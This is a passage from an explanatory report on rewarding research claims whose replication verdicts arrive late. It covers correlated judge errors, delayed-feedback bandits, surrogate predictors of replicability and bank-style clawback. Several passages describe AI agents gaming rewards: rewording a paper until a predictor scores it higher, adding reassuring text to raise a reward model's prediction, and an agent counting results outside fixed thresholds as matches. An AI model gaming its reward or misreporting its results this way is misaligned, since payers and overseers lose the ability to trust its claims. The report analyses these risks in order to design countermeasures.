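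A less correlated checker can be worse if it is also less accurate. In Hossain and colleagues' test, the three leading models were right about 92% of the time and the smaller ones about 66%. Suppose a payer accepts a verdict only when two judges agree. If both judges are leading models, whose errors have a correlation of 0.56, about 5.1% of accepted verdicts are wrong. If one is a leading model and the other a smaller one, with an error correlation of 0.07, about 5.5% are wrong. The mixed pair also disagrees on 35% of questions, compared with 6% for the leading pair, so the payer has to settle far more cases some other way.

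These judges answered short questions, whereas a replicator can run an experiment and get an unexpected result. Such a result may correct some shared errors, so the correlations for research claims could be lower. But they could be higher for exact copies, which none of these panels tested.

### Twelve runs of one agent

Hans and Bilionis had the same agent, Codex with GPT-5.4, try to replicate each of four papers three times. The runs didn't share code or results, and the agent could not use the original authors' code. Across the twelve runs, the agent matched all 158 of its own targets.

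Repeating the work showed how much the results varied, which the payer could not have learned from a single run. In three attempts to recover one coefficient of an equation, the errors were 7.3%, 0.14% and 0.014%. The papers often left out random seeds and other details that would determine the exact result.

Repeated runs also help separate an agent's mistakes from problems in a paper. In one of three runs on the same paper, the agent replaced 11 of its 71 recorded executions after errors or corrections. The other two runs needed 12 executions each and replaced none. If one copy fails to replicate a claim and two succeed, the payer has reason to suspect a mistake in the failed attempt before doubting the claim.

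Copies can also reveal missing instructions. One paper described a simulation of fluid flowing past a cylinder but didn't provide the simulation data or all the steps for processing it. The agent could reproduce the general form of the equations but couldn't verify the exact coefficients. However, copies can hide a gap by all filling it with the same guess. For example, if a paper never states its learning rate and every copy assumes the same one, the paper will look complete.

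The agreement among the twelve runs is weaker evidence that the claims are true, because the agent chose its own standard for each target. When Hans and Bilionis applied fixed thresholds to 39 numerical results, two fell outside them, although the agent had counted both as matches. One had an error of 4.8% against a limit of 1%, and the other had an error of 16.4% against a limit of 10%.

The experiment also included no claims known to be false, so it can't show how often three copies would confirm a false one. Bilionis co-wrote one of the four papers, and the others are well known. GPT-5.4 may have been trained on their methods, or even their code, and keeping the authors' files out of the workspace wouldn't undo that.

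### Choosing a more independent check

The table shows which kinds of dependence each remedy removes if the payer changes nothing else.

| Remedy | Shared weights and training data | Shared prompt or notes | Shared code libraries | Shared reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another developer's model | Partly | No | No | Usually |
| A copy rewrites the code from the paper alone | No | Mostly | Only if it avoids the same libraries | No |
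| A copy tests new data | Only memorised answers | No | No | No |
| A copy uses new physical measurements | Only memorised answers | No | No | No |
| Human review | Mostly | Only if the reviewer works without the notes | Only if the reviewer examines them | Yes, if someone pays the reviewer separately |

Switching to another developer's model is often the easiest change, but the payer should choose an accurate model that makes different mistakes from the claimant's. The payer should also withhold the claimant's notes, since a new model that follows them will repeat the choices in them.

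A copy that rewrites the code from the paper may write the same bug again. For example, the agents that used the wrong circle all worked separately, but from the same specification. The replicator can guard against a faulty library by calculating the main score with a second, unrelated program, which usually takes much less work than repeating the whole experiment.

New test data help most when the model may have memorised the old answers, provided someone collected the new data after the model's training ended. Physical measurements can contradict a prediction that every copy makes. If method A is supposed to predict an alloy's strength, a laboratory can make the alloy and measure the force needed to break it. The payer still needs someone other than a copy to choose the measurement, because a copy might pick a test that would not reveal the error.

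Human reviewers have different training and can question the design, but they aren't fully independent of one another either. Kohli estimates that ten people's labels on the same language tasks would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent labels, assuming the people are interchangeable. Like the leakage auditor described earlier, reviewers also need the agent's code and logs.

Until a payer has evidence that copies make different mistakes, it should count all their passes as one check. It can test this by giving two copies 100 claims that it knows to be false. If each copy passes 20 claims and 15 of those are the same, the correlation between their mistakes is about 0.69. Two independent checkers with the same error rate would have only about four in common.

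## Learning from rewards that arrive late

An independent check takes time, so a research group or an AI agent in training has to decide what to work on next before it learns whether its latest claim replicated. A group with ten possible directions would like to concentrate on the ones whose claims replicate, but it can learn which those are only from claims it announced some time ago.

### Choosing between research directions

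Mathematicians call this kind of choice a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. A learner has K options, picks one in each of T rounds and sees the reward only for the option it picked. Here the options are research directions, each round produces one claim, and the reward is 1 if the claim replicates and 0 if it doesn't.

Regret is the reward a learner loses by not having chosen the best option from the start. If option i has an average reward of μᵢ and the best option has an average reward of μ*, then

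expected regret = sum over all options of (μ* − μᵢ) × (expected number of times the learner picks option i)

Suppose 60% of claims in the best direction replicate, compared with 40% in each of the other nine. A learner that makes 150 of its 1,000 claims in the worse directions has a regret of 0.2 × 150, or 30 replicated claims.

In the fixed-delay formulas below, the delay d is the number of further claims the learner makes before the verdict on a claim arrives. It is 6 for a laboratory that announces two claims a year and waits three years for each verdict, and 200 for an AI agent that announces 200 claims a day and waits one day. Making claims faster without checking them faster increases d.

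### When delay adds to regret and when it multiplies it

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, showed that the cost of delay depends on how the rewards arise. If each option's rewards come from a fixed probability distribution, delay adds to regret:

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + sum of (μ* − μᵢ)Gᵢ

Gᵢ is the expected peak number of verdicts outstanding for direction i, which is at most d if every delay is d. The result assumes that a verdict's delay doesn't depend on what the verdict is. The method runs an ordinary bandit algorithm and stores surplus verdicts from each direction until the algorithm next needs one. An old verdict is as useful as a new one because the direction's success rate hasn't changed.

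In the adversarial case, rewards can follow any sequence, and regret compares the learner with the best single option for that sequence. Joulani and his co-authors run several copies of an ordinary algorithm, and each copy waits for the verdict on its last choice before making another. With a fixed delay of d rounds, there are d + 1 copies, each making T/(d + 1) choices. If an ordinary algorithm's regret is √(KT) for T choices among K options, the copies' combined regret is (d + 1)√(KT/(d + 1)), or √((d + 1)KT), so the delay multiplies regret by √(d + 1). The paper gave no matching lower bounds for bandits, so a better method remained possible.

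Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues (2016), in *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits*, give a method for fixed delays. They run a single copy of Exp3, an algorithm that picks options at random and gives higher probabilities to those that have done well, and update it whenever a verdict arrives. If the algorithm adjusts the probabilities slowly enough, they can't change much while verdicts are outstanding. With K options, T rounds and a delay of d rounds, regret is then of order √((K + d)T), ignoring logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can improve on that order.

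Research verdicts take different amounts of time to arrive. For such unequal delays, Thune, Cesa-Bianchi and Seldin (2019), in *Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandits with Unrestricted Delays*, proved a bound of order √((KT + D) ln K), where D is the sum of all the delays. The learner must know either T and D in advance or each delay when it makes the choice, for example because a laboratory has quoted a waiting time. Zimmert and Seldin (2019), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Bandits with Arbitrary Delays*, removed both requirements and proved a bound of 4√(KT) + √(8D ln K), which is the best possible apart from the constants.

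The table shows these adversarial bounds, with constants omitted, for 10 directions, 1,000 claims and a delay of 200, so D is about 200,000.

| Result | Regret | In the example | What the learner must know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No delay | √(KT) | 100 | Nothing |
| Joulani and colleagues | √((d + 1)KT) | 1,418 | Nothing about the delays |
| Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues | √((K + d)T ln K) | 695 | The fixed delay |
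| Thune and colleagues | √((KT + D) ln K) | 695 | T and D, or each delay when choosing |
| Zimmert and Seldin | √(KT) + √(D ln K) | 779 | Nothing |

The delay term √(dT ln K) is about 680, nearly seven times the ordinary term of 100. With ten directions, the delay term is larger once the delay exceeds about four claims.

The delay term is so large because, in the worst case, the directions' success rates change every 200 claims. The learner has already committed the next block of 200 by the time it sees the results of the previous one. Its 1,000 claims are effectively five choices of 200 claims each, which is too few for good and bad luck to average out.

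These figures show how regret grows but don't estimate how much a real learner would lose. With its constants included, Zimmert and Seldin's bound for 1,000 claims is about 2,300 replicated claims, more than the 1,000 that a learner could possibly lose. The bound doesn't fall below the number of claims until there are about 5,400 of them, or below a tenth of the number of claims until there are about 540,000.

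Delay does much less harm when the success rates are fixed. A learner that spreads its first 200 claims evenly over the ten directions makes 180 of them in the nine worse ones and loses about 36 replicated claims before the first verdict arrives. After that, its information is always 200 claims old but still accurate, because the rates don't change.

The harm from delay also depends on the algorithm. UCB, a standard method, picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate. These estimates hardly change while verdicts are outstanding, so UCB can put 200 claims into one direction, then 200 into another. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues, 2021) shows that, with K options and a delay of d, the delay can add regret of order Kd with UCB but only d with successive elimination, which rotates among all the options and drops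 those that are clearly worse. In the paper's simulations with 20 options, successive elimination began to outperform UCB at a delay of around 200.

A learner may also do better by ignoring very late verdicts. Suppose 950 verdicts each arrive after two further claims, and another 50 each arrive after 900. The delay term √(D ln K) is then about 330. If the learner ignores the 50 slow verdicts, it loses at most 50 replicated claims, and the delay term for the rest is 66, for a total of about 116. Thune and colleagues prove that ignoring slow verdicts works when the delay doesn't depend on the chosen option. If most of the slow verdicts come from one direction, a learner that ignores them may never find out how good that direction is.

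### When successes and failures arrive at different times

Suppose successful replications arrive after three months, while failures take twelve because replicators repeat the experiment and authors object. Six months after the claims are announced, a learner has received only successes, so a research direction whose claims replicate 60% of the time and one whose claims replicate 40% of the time both appear to have a perfect record.

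If the delays are known, the learner can correct this by dividing the number of reported successes by the number of claims it has announced, rather than by the number of verdicts it has received. At six months, every success has arrived, so any claim without a verdict must be a failure. This gives the correct rates of 60% and 40% without waiting for the failures to be reported.

Vernade, Cappé and Perchet (2017), in *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions*, developed this correction for online advertising, where a sale may come days after someone sees an advert and no message ever reports that there will be no sale. They cite data from the advertising company Criteo in which only 35% of sales occurred within an hour and about 13% came from adverts more than two weeks old. Their estimate is

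success rate = successes reported so far / sum of each trial's chance that a success would have been reported by now

Suppose a learner has 100 recent claims, for which half of all eventual successes would have arrived by now, and 100 older claims, for which 90% would have. If 56 successes have arrived, the estimated success rate is 56 divided by 50 + 90 = 140, or 40%. Counting claims with no success yet as failures would give 28%, and leaving them out would give 100%.

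Vernade and her co-authors assume that the delay distribution is known and the same for every option, and argue that historical data can supply it. This assumption may be unrealistic for research directions. Suppose one direction has a success rate of 60% and another 40%, and half of the first direction's successes have arrived but all of the second's. A learner that uses the average of 75% for both will estimate their success rates at 40% and 53%, and so prefer the worse direction.

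Lancewicki and colleagues allow the delays to be unknown to the learner and to depend on the outcomes. Their algorithm calculates the highest possible success rate for each option by counting every missing verdict as a success, and the lowest by counting every missing verdict as a failure. It adds a margin for chance to each rate and drops an option only when its highest rate is below another option's lowest.

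Suppose the learner has made 100 claims in each of two directions. In direction A, 40 claims have failed and 60 have no verdict yet, so the success rate will be between 0% and 60%. In direction B, 40 have succeeded and 60 have no verdict yet, so the rate will be between 40% and 100%. The learner keeps both directions because these ranges overlap, even though B looks far better. If all the remaining claims succeed in A and fail in B, A's rate will be 60% and B's 40%.

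Lancewicki and colleagues simulated a similar case by delaying the best option's successes and the other options' failures by 5,000 rounds. UCB favoured the worse options early on and never made up the loss. Ordinary successive elimination dropped the best option altogether.

Being this cautious means waiting longer. When delays don't depend on outcomes, the added regret grows with the median delay, because the first half of the verdicts to arrive are a fair sample of the rest. When delays do depend on outcomes and the directions differ by 20 percentage points, the bound on regret depends on how long 95% of the verdicts take to arrive.

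Some verdicts never arrive. Han (2026), in *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays*, gives the example of a verification service that confirms correct and incorrect predictions at different speeds and leaves some unreported. The preprint describes an algorithm that counts missing rewards as successes and divides its attempts evenly among the options close to the leader. Unlike Lancewicki and colleagues' bound, the algorithm's regret bound doesn't require any verdicts from the best option, although its constants are very large.

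Han also proves that no algorithm can learn if too many verdicts are missing. Suppose that in each of two directions, 20% of verdicts never arrive and the other 80% are split evenly between successes and failures. If the missing claims are all true in one direction and all false in the other, the real success rates are 60% and 40%, but the reports from the two directions look identical. A learner that guesses between them will average about 100 fewer replicated claims per 1,000 than one that always chooses the better direction, however long it continues.

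About 17% of the replications that SCORE's teams started gave no verdict. If that share were the same in every field, missing verdicts alone could hide a difference of up to 17 percentage points between two fields. A payer can reduce this problem by following up on a random sample of the replications without verdicts until each one has a verdict.

### Which decision earned the reward

A bandit algorithm treats each claim as a single choice, but an AI agent may make hundreds of decisions before it makes a claim, such as which baseline to use and when to stop tuning. Working out which of those decisions led to the reward is called temporal credit assignment.

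Many learning algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying a reward by a factor such as 0.99 for every step of delay. A trivial claim that earns a reward of 1 after 50 steps then counts as 0.61, while an important claim that earns 10 after 500 steps counts as 0.07, so the agent would learn to prefer the trivial claim. A developer can avoid this by not discounting for the time an agent spends waiting for a check. For people, a payer could raise the reward to make up for the wait.

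Even without discounting, a learner can infer little about any single decision from one pass-or-fail verdict. Suppose that testing a method with five seeds instead of one raises a claim's chance of replicating from 50% to 52%. A learner would need about 9,800 claims tested each way to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. If the improvement were 20 percentage points, it would need about 100 of each.

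An AI agent may also have changed before the verdict arrives. Exp3 corrects for changes in its own probabilities by dividing each result by the probability it gave that choice at the time. A similar correction is difficult to apply to a long series of decisions. If today's model is 1% more likely than the old one to make each of 300 recorded decisions, the correction multiplies the weight of that record by about 20, so a few old claims could dominate the training. The developer must also have saved the old probabilities.

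*RUDDER* (2018) moves parts of a late reward back to the steps that earned it. It trains a neural network to predict the final reward from the steps so far, and rewards each step by how much it changes the prediction. Suppose the network gives a claim a 50% chance of replicating at the start. The agent sets aside fresh test data, and the prediction rises to 60%. The agent tunes only its own method, and the prediction falls to 45%. It then tests five seeds, and the prediction rises to 70%. The three steps receive rewards of 0.10, −0.15 and 0.25. If the claim replicates, the remaining 0.30 goes to the end of the sequence.

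As the delay grew from 10 to 50 steps in RUDDER's experiments, a method that waits for the final reward needed nearly seven times as much training, while RUDDER needed about 10% more. Q-learning, which passes rewards back one step at a time, needed about seven times as much training at a delay of 40 steps as at a delay of 10. These delays are short compared with a research project, and the experiments could produce new outcomes far faster than replicators can.

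*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several ways to divide a final reward among the steps that led to it. The simplest gives every step an equal share. Another estimates a reward for each step so that the sum is as close as possible to the final reward, and a version that takes less computation does this with random subsets of the steps.

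Redistribution doesn't make the verdict arrive sooner, and it works only as well as the network predicts verdicts. If the agent learns to write a reassuring paragraph that raises the prediction from 70% to 90%, the verdict eventually cancels the gain, so the total reward stays the same. But a learner that uses only each step's own reward would still reinforce the paragraph. The developer has to keep retraining the network on new verdicts, including verdicts on claims where the agent tried to raise the prediction this way.

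Faraday, the replication agent described earlier, avoids the long wait because an AI judge provides its reward within minutes, but the judge's score is only a proxy.

### Using early results while waiting

Some evidence about a claim arrives before the final verdict. For example, a replicator can retrain a model with new seeds in a day, while collecting a new test set takes months. *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations* (2020) studies bandit problems with early signals of this kind, where conditions change over time.

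Suppose that in past records, 70% of claims that survived retraining later replicated, compared with 10% of those that didn't. In direction A, 80% of recent claims survived retraining, so the learner can expect 58% to replicate (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 10%). In direction B, 40% survived, so the expected rate is 34%. The learner can start moving towards A months before the replication results arrive, and the payer could base a provisional reward on the prediction.

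This works only while the link between the early result and the verdict stays the same. If agents start choosing claims because they survive retraining, more claims may survive without more of them being true. Early results are also less useful for comparing directions if the link differs from one direction to another. For example, it would differ if one direction relied on a leaked test set, because retraining doesn't expose the leak.

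### Claims that rest on earlier claims

Research claims also depend on one another. Suppose an agent's final claim holds only if four earlier claims also hold, and each of the five has an independent 90% chance of being true. The final claim then has a 59% chance of holding. If a perfect check shows that it doesn't, the chance that any particular one of the five is false rises only from 10% to 24%. Whoever assigns the reward needs separate checks to find the error.

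Waiting for each verdict before starting the next claim avoids building on errors but takes much longer. If each check takes three months, five successive claims require 15 months of waiting. If the agent doesn't wait, about 0.9 of the five claims, on average, will rest on a false one. In the earlier example with gaming, where only 53% of announced claims were true, the average would be about three. Waiting is more worthwhile when the first claims are less reliable, and checking the first claim in a chain protects all the later ones.

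A verdict on a later claim can also provide evidence about an earlier one. Suppose the earlier claim has a 53% chance of being true, and the later claim has a 60% chance of passing its check if the earlier one is true and a 5% chance if it is false. A pass raises the chance that the earlier claim is true to 93%, and a failure lowers it to about 32%. If the earlier claim's own check is slow, the payer could release part of its credit on this evidence. But the payer shouldn't treat every later claim as separate evidence. If 20 claims rest on the same faulty dataset and all fail, the learner should count one error against the research direction rather than 20.

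### Why the theory fits research careers poorly

A scientist who makes two claims a year for 30 years makes 60 in total. If the scientist chooses among ten directions and waits three years for each result, the delay is six claims, and Zimmert and Seldin's bound is about 53 even without its constants. A guarantee of losing no more than 53 replicated claims out of 60 is of little use.

Sharing verdicts helps, but each added learner helps less. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also studied N learners who face the same problem and share their results. If all of them share with each other, each learner's regret is of order √((d + 1 + K/N)T ln K). For the scientist with 60 claims, this is about 48 when working alone and 33 in a group of ten. A group of a hundred lowers it only to about 31, because sharing verdicts doesn't make them arrive faster.

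A researcher on a two-year contract may leave before the first verdict arrives at three years. Learning then depends on whether the employer or funder keeps the records and uses them to advise the next researcher. The verdict can still affect the first researcher's pay or reputation, but only if the credit follows them to the next job.

The usual definition of regret is also too weak a standard for a changing field. Suppose direction A has a 60% success rate for the first 500 claims and 20% for the next 500, while direction B has the reverse. Either direction alone gives 400 replicated claims, so a learner that gets 400 has no regret. Switching at the right time would have given 600. If each verdict arrives 200 claims late, a learner that relies only on verdicts gets no sign of the change until it has made 200 more claims.

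The adversarial bounds described above cover such changes only when the sequence of rewards doesn't depend on what the learner does. In research, rewards often do depend on earlier choices, because early claims use up a direction's easy questions or produce tools that make later questions easier. Accurate verdicts on old claims can then be a poor guide to which direction to pursue next.

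## Predicted replicability as an interim reward

Replications in the Reproducibility Project: Psychology took an average of 314 days. To avoid leaving a researcher or learning agent without reward for that long, an evaluator could predict each claim's chance of replicating and give some of the reward early, based on the prediction. This provisional reward is called a surrogate reward. The evaluator corrects the total when the replication result arrives.

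### How a predictor is built

A predictor learns from past claims whose replication outcomes are known, then estimates the probability that a new claim will replicate. It can use statistics (such as the p-value and sample size), the text of the paper, details about the authors and journal, or other people's forecasts.

Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, predict replication with an artificial market in which simple programs trade contracts on whether a claim will replicate. Each program represents one past study and buys contracts when a new paper resembles that study. The final price of a "will replicate" contract is the prediction. They trained the market on 402 replication outcomes, 252 of them from psychology, using 41 features extracted from each paper. During training, programs that make money survive and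 produce slightly altered copies.

Developers have to validate a predictor on claims it hasn't seen. Chakravorti and colleagues held back 30 claims from SCORE. The artificial market priced all 30 between 0.61 and 0.76, so it predicted that every one would replicate. Seventeen did, which gave the market an accuracy of 57%, the same as always predicting replication.

The Brier score is a stricter measure. It is the average squared gap between the predicted chance of success and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better, and predicting 50% for every claim scores 0.25. The artificial market's published prices score 0.249. When human researchers traded alongside the programs, the score was 0.246. Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that the mixed markets mostly matched or beat the artificial ones, but they tested only five claims in each field, so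 the differences could easily be due to chance.

A predictor also learns whatever definition of success its training data uses. If it was trained on whether replications were statistically significant, it can't predict whether an effect will keep its original size.

### Statistics and writing style

In *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019) trained statistical models on 131 replications from psychology and economics. In a preregistered test on 21 new experiments, the models were right 71% of the time. Thirteen of the experiments replicated, so always predicting replication would have been right 62% of the time. The models' AUC was 0.73. AUC is the chance that a predictor scores a randomly chosen claim that replicated above one that didn't, and guessing gives 0.5.

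In 2023, Wu Youyou and colleagues trained a model on the text of 388 replicated studies and used it to score more than 14,000 psychology papers. *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* found duplicate papers in the training data, which can inflate a model's measured accuracy if copies end up in both the training and test sets. The critique also found that the predictions were correlated with features that don't cause a result to replicate, such as language style. AI Snake Oil's *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability* rejected the whole approach.

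Style may still carry some information about whether a result will replicate. *The Language of Non Replicable Research* examined 299 studies and found that a paper's text improved predictions beyond metadata alone. Perhaps researchers who doubt a result describe it differently. Such differences would help a payer only while authors had no reason to change how they write.

### Markets and p-values

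In prediction markets, researchers trade contracts that pay $1 if a finding replicates and nothing if it doesn't, so the price serves as the predicted chance of replication. Dreber and colleagues reported an early example in 2015, using studies from the Reproducibility Project: Psychology. Gordon (2019) pooled the markets from four replication projects and found that the markets were right about 75 of 103 findings (73%), with a Brier score of 0.192. The share of findings that replicated ranged from 39% to 62% across the projects, so always betting on the more common outcome would have been right at most 62% of the time.

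According to the blog Replication Index, simply predicting success whenever the original p-value is below 0.005 works nearly as well as prediction markets. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (Vu and Faridani, 2026) uses only original test statistics to estimate how common effects of different sizes are in a field, then calculates how often a finding with a given p-value should be significant again. On 70 studies, the model had a Brier score of 0.216, compared with 0.220 for prediction markets (lower is better). The difference is tiny, and the markets did better in one of the three fields, but the model costs almost nothing to run.

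The model predicts a low chance of replication for results that only just reach significance. If a finding has a p-value of 0.05 and the replication is the same size as the original study, the predicted chance of success is 25% in experimental economics, 22% in psychology and 10% in experimental social science. A predicted chance of 80% requires a p-value of about 0.0001 or less, though larger replications would have better odds.

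### People and machines in SCORE

SCORE collected human forecasts for 3,000 papers and tested them on 37 replications. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* reports a median AUC of 0.76 for both methods of collecting forecasts. Median accuracy was 73% for Replication Markets, which used surveys and trading, and 68% for the repliCATS project, which used structured group discussion. The 76% and 78% in the Center for Open Science's summary are the best results for the two methods rather than the medians. With only 37 outcomes, an accuracy of 73% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 59% to 87%.

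MachMachine predictions did worse in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated three systems: Synthetic Markets, MACROSCORE and A+. Developers designed these systems to predict human experts' judgements of claims. The systems' scores modestly matched the distribution of those judgements, but failed to separate claims that replicated from claims that didn't. Both results are possible because a system can match the overall distribution while giving high scores to claims that don't replicate.

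### A public competition

The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) invited teams to predict whether claims would replicate, using any automated method, including language models. Teams received the text of each claim and, where available, its effect size and p-value. The first round's outcomes were unpublished, so a language model couldn't have learned them in training.

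| Round | Teams | Claims scored | Claims that replicated | Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | Gap in replication rate between top and bottom fifths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 132 | 52% | 0 | 4 points |
| 2 | 15 | 130 | 55% | 15 | 45 points |
| 3 | 15 | 41 | 46% | 8 | 32 points |

Teams in the second round could train on the outcomes of the first. The preprint *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that median accuracy rose from 51% to 63%, and median AUC from 0.53 to 0.66. Some of the improvement may have come from the seven new teams, and 63% is only eight points better than always predicting successful replication. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* says models would need to score consistently below 0.20 to be a viable way to evaluate research.

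The third round used claims from a different project, on health behaviour. According to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*, the claims teams were most confident about replicated much less often than predicted. The teams may have expected the higher replication rates of earlier rounds.

In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) had language models answer as the participants in 14 behavioural studies and checked whether the original effects appeared. The best model had an F1 score of 77%. But nine of the 14 studies had replicated, so if F1 treats replication as the positive outcome, predicting replication for all 14 would score 78%. The replications had also taken place before the test, so the models may have seen the results in training.

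### When a surrogate is valid

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition for replacing a slow outcome in a medical trial with a faster one. Among patients with the same fast outcome, the slow outcome must not depend on which treatment they received. With Y for the slow outcome, S for the surrogate and Z for the treatment, this is

Pr(Y | S, Z) = Pr(Y | S)

When assigning research credit, Y is whether a claim replicates, S is the predicted probability that it will, and Z is the rule for rewarding authors. Claims with a score of 0.70 must replicate at the same rate whether or not their authors are rewarded for the score.

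The surrogate index, developed by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues, combines several fast outcomes into one prediction of the slow one. It needs the same condition to hold for the whole set of fast outcomes, and their link to the slow outcome to be the same in the old data as in the new.

None of the tests described above can establish how well the scores would work once authors have a reason to raise them, because nobody rewarded authors in those tests for a high predicted chance of replication.

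### Raising the score without improving the claim

Suppose that in past papers, 70% of claims replicated if the paper discussed the study's limitations in detail, and 40% replicated if it didn't. A predictor learns this pattern. Once its predictions affect researchers' pay, those who would have left out the limitations add a paragraph about them. The predicted replication rate for their claims rises from 40% to 70%, but their claims still replicate 40% of the time. If there are 500 claims from each group, the average prediction is now 70%, but the true rate is 55%.

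Some features, such as sample size, are safer to reward. An author who collects a larger sample gets a higher score but also gives the payer a more precise estimate. P-values are a harder case. Vu and Faridani calculate that misreporting a p-value of 0.06 as 0.049 barely changes a finding's predicted chance of replicating, so authors gain little from small adjustments. However, an economist who tried enough analyses to turn a p-value of 0.05 into 0.00006 would raise the prediction from 25% to 80%.

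AI agents can quickly search for a higher score. If rewording a paper produces score changes with a standard deviation of 10 points, an agent that writes ten versions and submits the best gains about 15 points on average. The payer can limit this by hiding the predictor and scoring only one version.

An author can also manipulate a market price by buying contracts. In a market with the kind of automatic pricing Chakravorti and colleagues used and a liquidity setting of $100, raising the price from 0.40 to 0.70 costs about $69 and buys 125 contracts. If the claim's true chance is 40%, the contracts are worth about $50 on average, so the author loses about $19, a small amount for a large advance of credit. Other traders can profit by pushing the price back down, if they notice and have enough money. In Chakravorti and colleagues' experiment, each participant had $25 to trade on each claim.

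### Correcting predictions with a random sample

A payer can estimate how far the scores have drifted from reality by replicating a random sample of the claims. Suppose 1,000 claims have an average predicted chance of 0.70. The payer draws 50 at random, and they replicate 15 percentage points less often than predicted. The corrected average is

mean prediction + mean of (outcome − prediction) in the sample = 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55

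This works even for a bad predictor, because the average error in a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the average error in all 1,000 claims. However, the payer must obtain a verdict on every claim it draws, including the difficult ones.

With n claims drawn from N, and s for the standard deviation of the errors in the sample, the standard error of the corrected average is

(s/√n) × √(1 − n/N)

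If every claim had a prediction of 0.70, the error would be 0.30 for each success and −0.70 for each failure. With 55% successes, the standard deviation of the errors is about 0.50, which gives a standard error of 0.069 and a 95% confidence interval for the success rate from about 0.42 to 0.68. The payer can be fairly sure that the predictions are too high, but not by how much. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points on either side would take about 380 replications.

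A predictor that can distinguish claims that will replicate from those that won't reduces s. The Brier score is the average squared error, so s² is the Brier score minus the square of the average error. With a Brier score of 0.22, s² is 0.22 − 0.15², or about 0.20, and the standard error falls to 0.061. Without such a predictor, the payer would need about 62 replications instead of 50 for the same precision.

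Subtracting 0.15 from every score corrects the total payment but not the individual payments. The authors who added a paragraph on limitations get 0.55 for claims that should earn 0.40, and the others get 0.55 for claims that should earn 0.70.

To remove the incentive to imitate, the payer can apply the correction to each claim it draws and scale it up by the chance of being drawn. Let p be the claim's predicted chance, y its outcome (1 or 0), and π the probability that the payer draws it. Then

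credit = p if the payer doesn't draw the claim
credit = p + (y − p)/π if it does

On average this payment equals the claim's real chance of replicating, whatever the predictor's score. Suppose π = 0.05 and an author uses imitation to raise a claim's score to 0.70 when its real chance is 0.40. The author usually receives 0.70. If the payer draws the claim for replication, the author receives 6.7 if it replicates and loses 13.3 if it doesn't. The average over all these outcomes is 0.40, so imitation earns nothing extra. Like the tenfold credit described earlier, swings this large could work for an AI agent's training reward but not for a scientist's pay.

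### How often to retrain

Teams in the public competition improved after they received recent outcomes from the same programme, but many of them then did worse on claims from another project. A payer should therefore retrain the predictor whenever a new batch of verdicts arrives, and test it again before using it in a new field. The evidence doesn't support any fixed schedule for retraining.

Random checks can also show when the predictor has gone out of date, but only slowly. The replication rate in the competition fell by nine points between the second and third rounds. A payer would need about 240 random checks for an 80% chance of detecting an error of that size at the 5% level, and about 86 to detect the 15-point error in the example. At 50 checks a year, the smaller error could go unnoticed for almost five years.

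Retraining also comes too late to catch the newest ways of gaming the predictor. If verdicts take a year, the latest training data describe how authors behaved a year ago. An AI agent that changes every day could exploit a weakness for a year before the predictor could learn about it.

### Which decisions a prediction can support

Predictions are safest to use for ranking claims to check, since a mistaken prediction only sends a replicator to a less useful claim. Current predictors may be good enough for this. In the third round of the competition, 61% of claims ranked in the top fifth replicated, compared with 29% in the bottom fifth. Authors would have some reason to raise their scores, because a replicator is less likely to check a claim that looks more likely to replicate. The payer therefore still needs the random draws described earlier.

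Small advances are riskier, but the losses can be tolerable. Suppose the payer advances 20% of full credit on each of 200 highly ranked claims, and 61% replicate, as in the third round. If the payer never recovers the advances on the 78 that fail, it loses the equivalent of 15.6 full credits. Advances also weaken the deterrent against false claims. With the careful replicator from earlier examples, a false claim that gets an advance earns 24% of full credit on average, compared with 5% if all credit is withheld until the check.

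No predictor so far is accurate enough for final payment. In the example of 450 claims announced after gaming, about 226 would pass a careful check. A predictor that was right 73% of the time about each kind of claim would pay for about 60 claims that would have failed and refuse about 61 that would have passed. Without further replications, the payer could not find out which decisions were wrong and would have no new outcomes for retraining the predictor.

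## Deferred pay and clawback in banking

Banks have long paid people before anyone knows how their work will turn out. Suppose a banker arranges loans that earn £5 million in fees this year and receives a £500,000 bonus. Three years later the borrowers default and the bank loses £20 million. If bonuses depend only on each year's profit, the banker keeps the £500,000 and has little reason to worry about defaults. Regulators counted such pay among the causes of the financial crisis that began in 2007. They now make banks hold back part of many bonuses and sometimes recover bonuses already paid.

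### From award to clawback

A bank awards a bonus for a year's work, pays some of it and defers the rest. The deferred part vests (becomes the banker's property) in instalments. Until an instalment vests, the bank can reduce or cancel it (malus). After that, the bank can recover the money only by getting the banker to repay it (clawback).

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body, set standards for these steps after the crisis. The FSB (2009) called for banks to defer around 40–60% of senior staff's bonuses for at least three years, and more than 60% for the most senior. It also called for staff to promise not to use insurance or trades to protect themselves from losing deferred pay.

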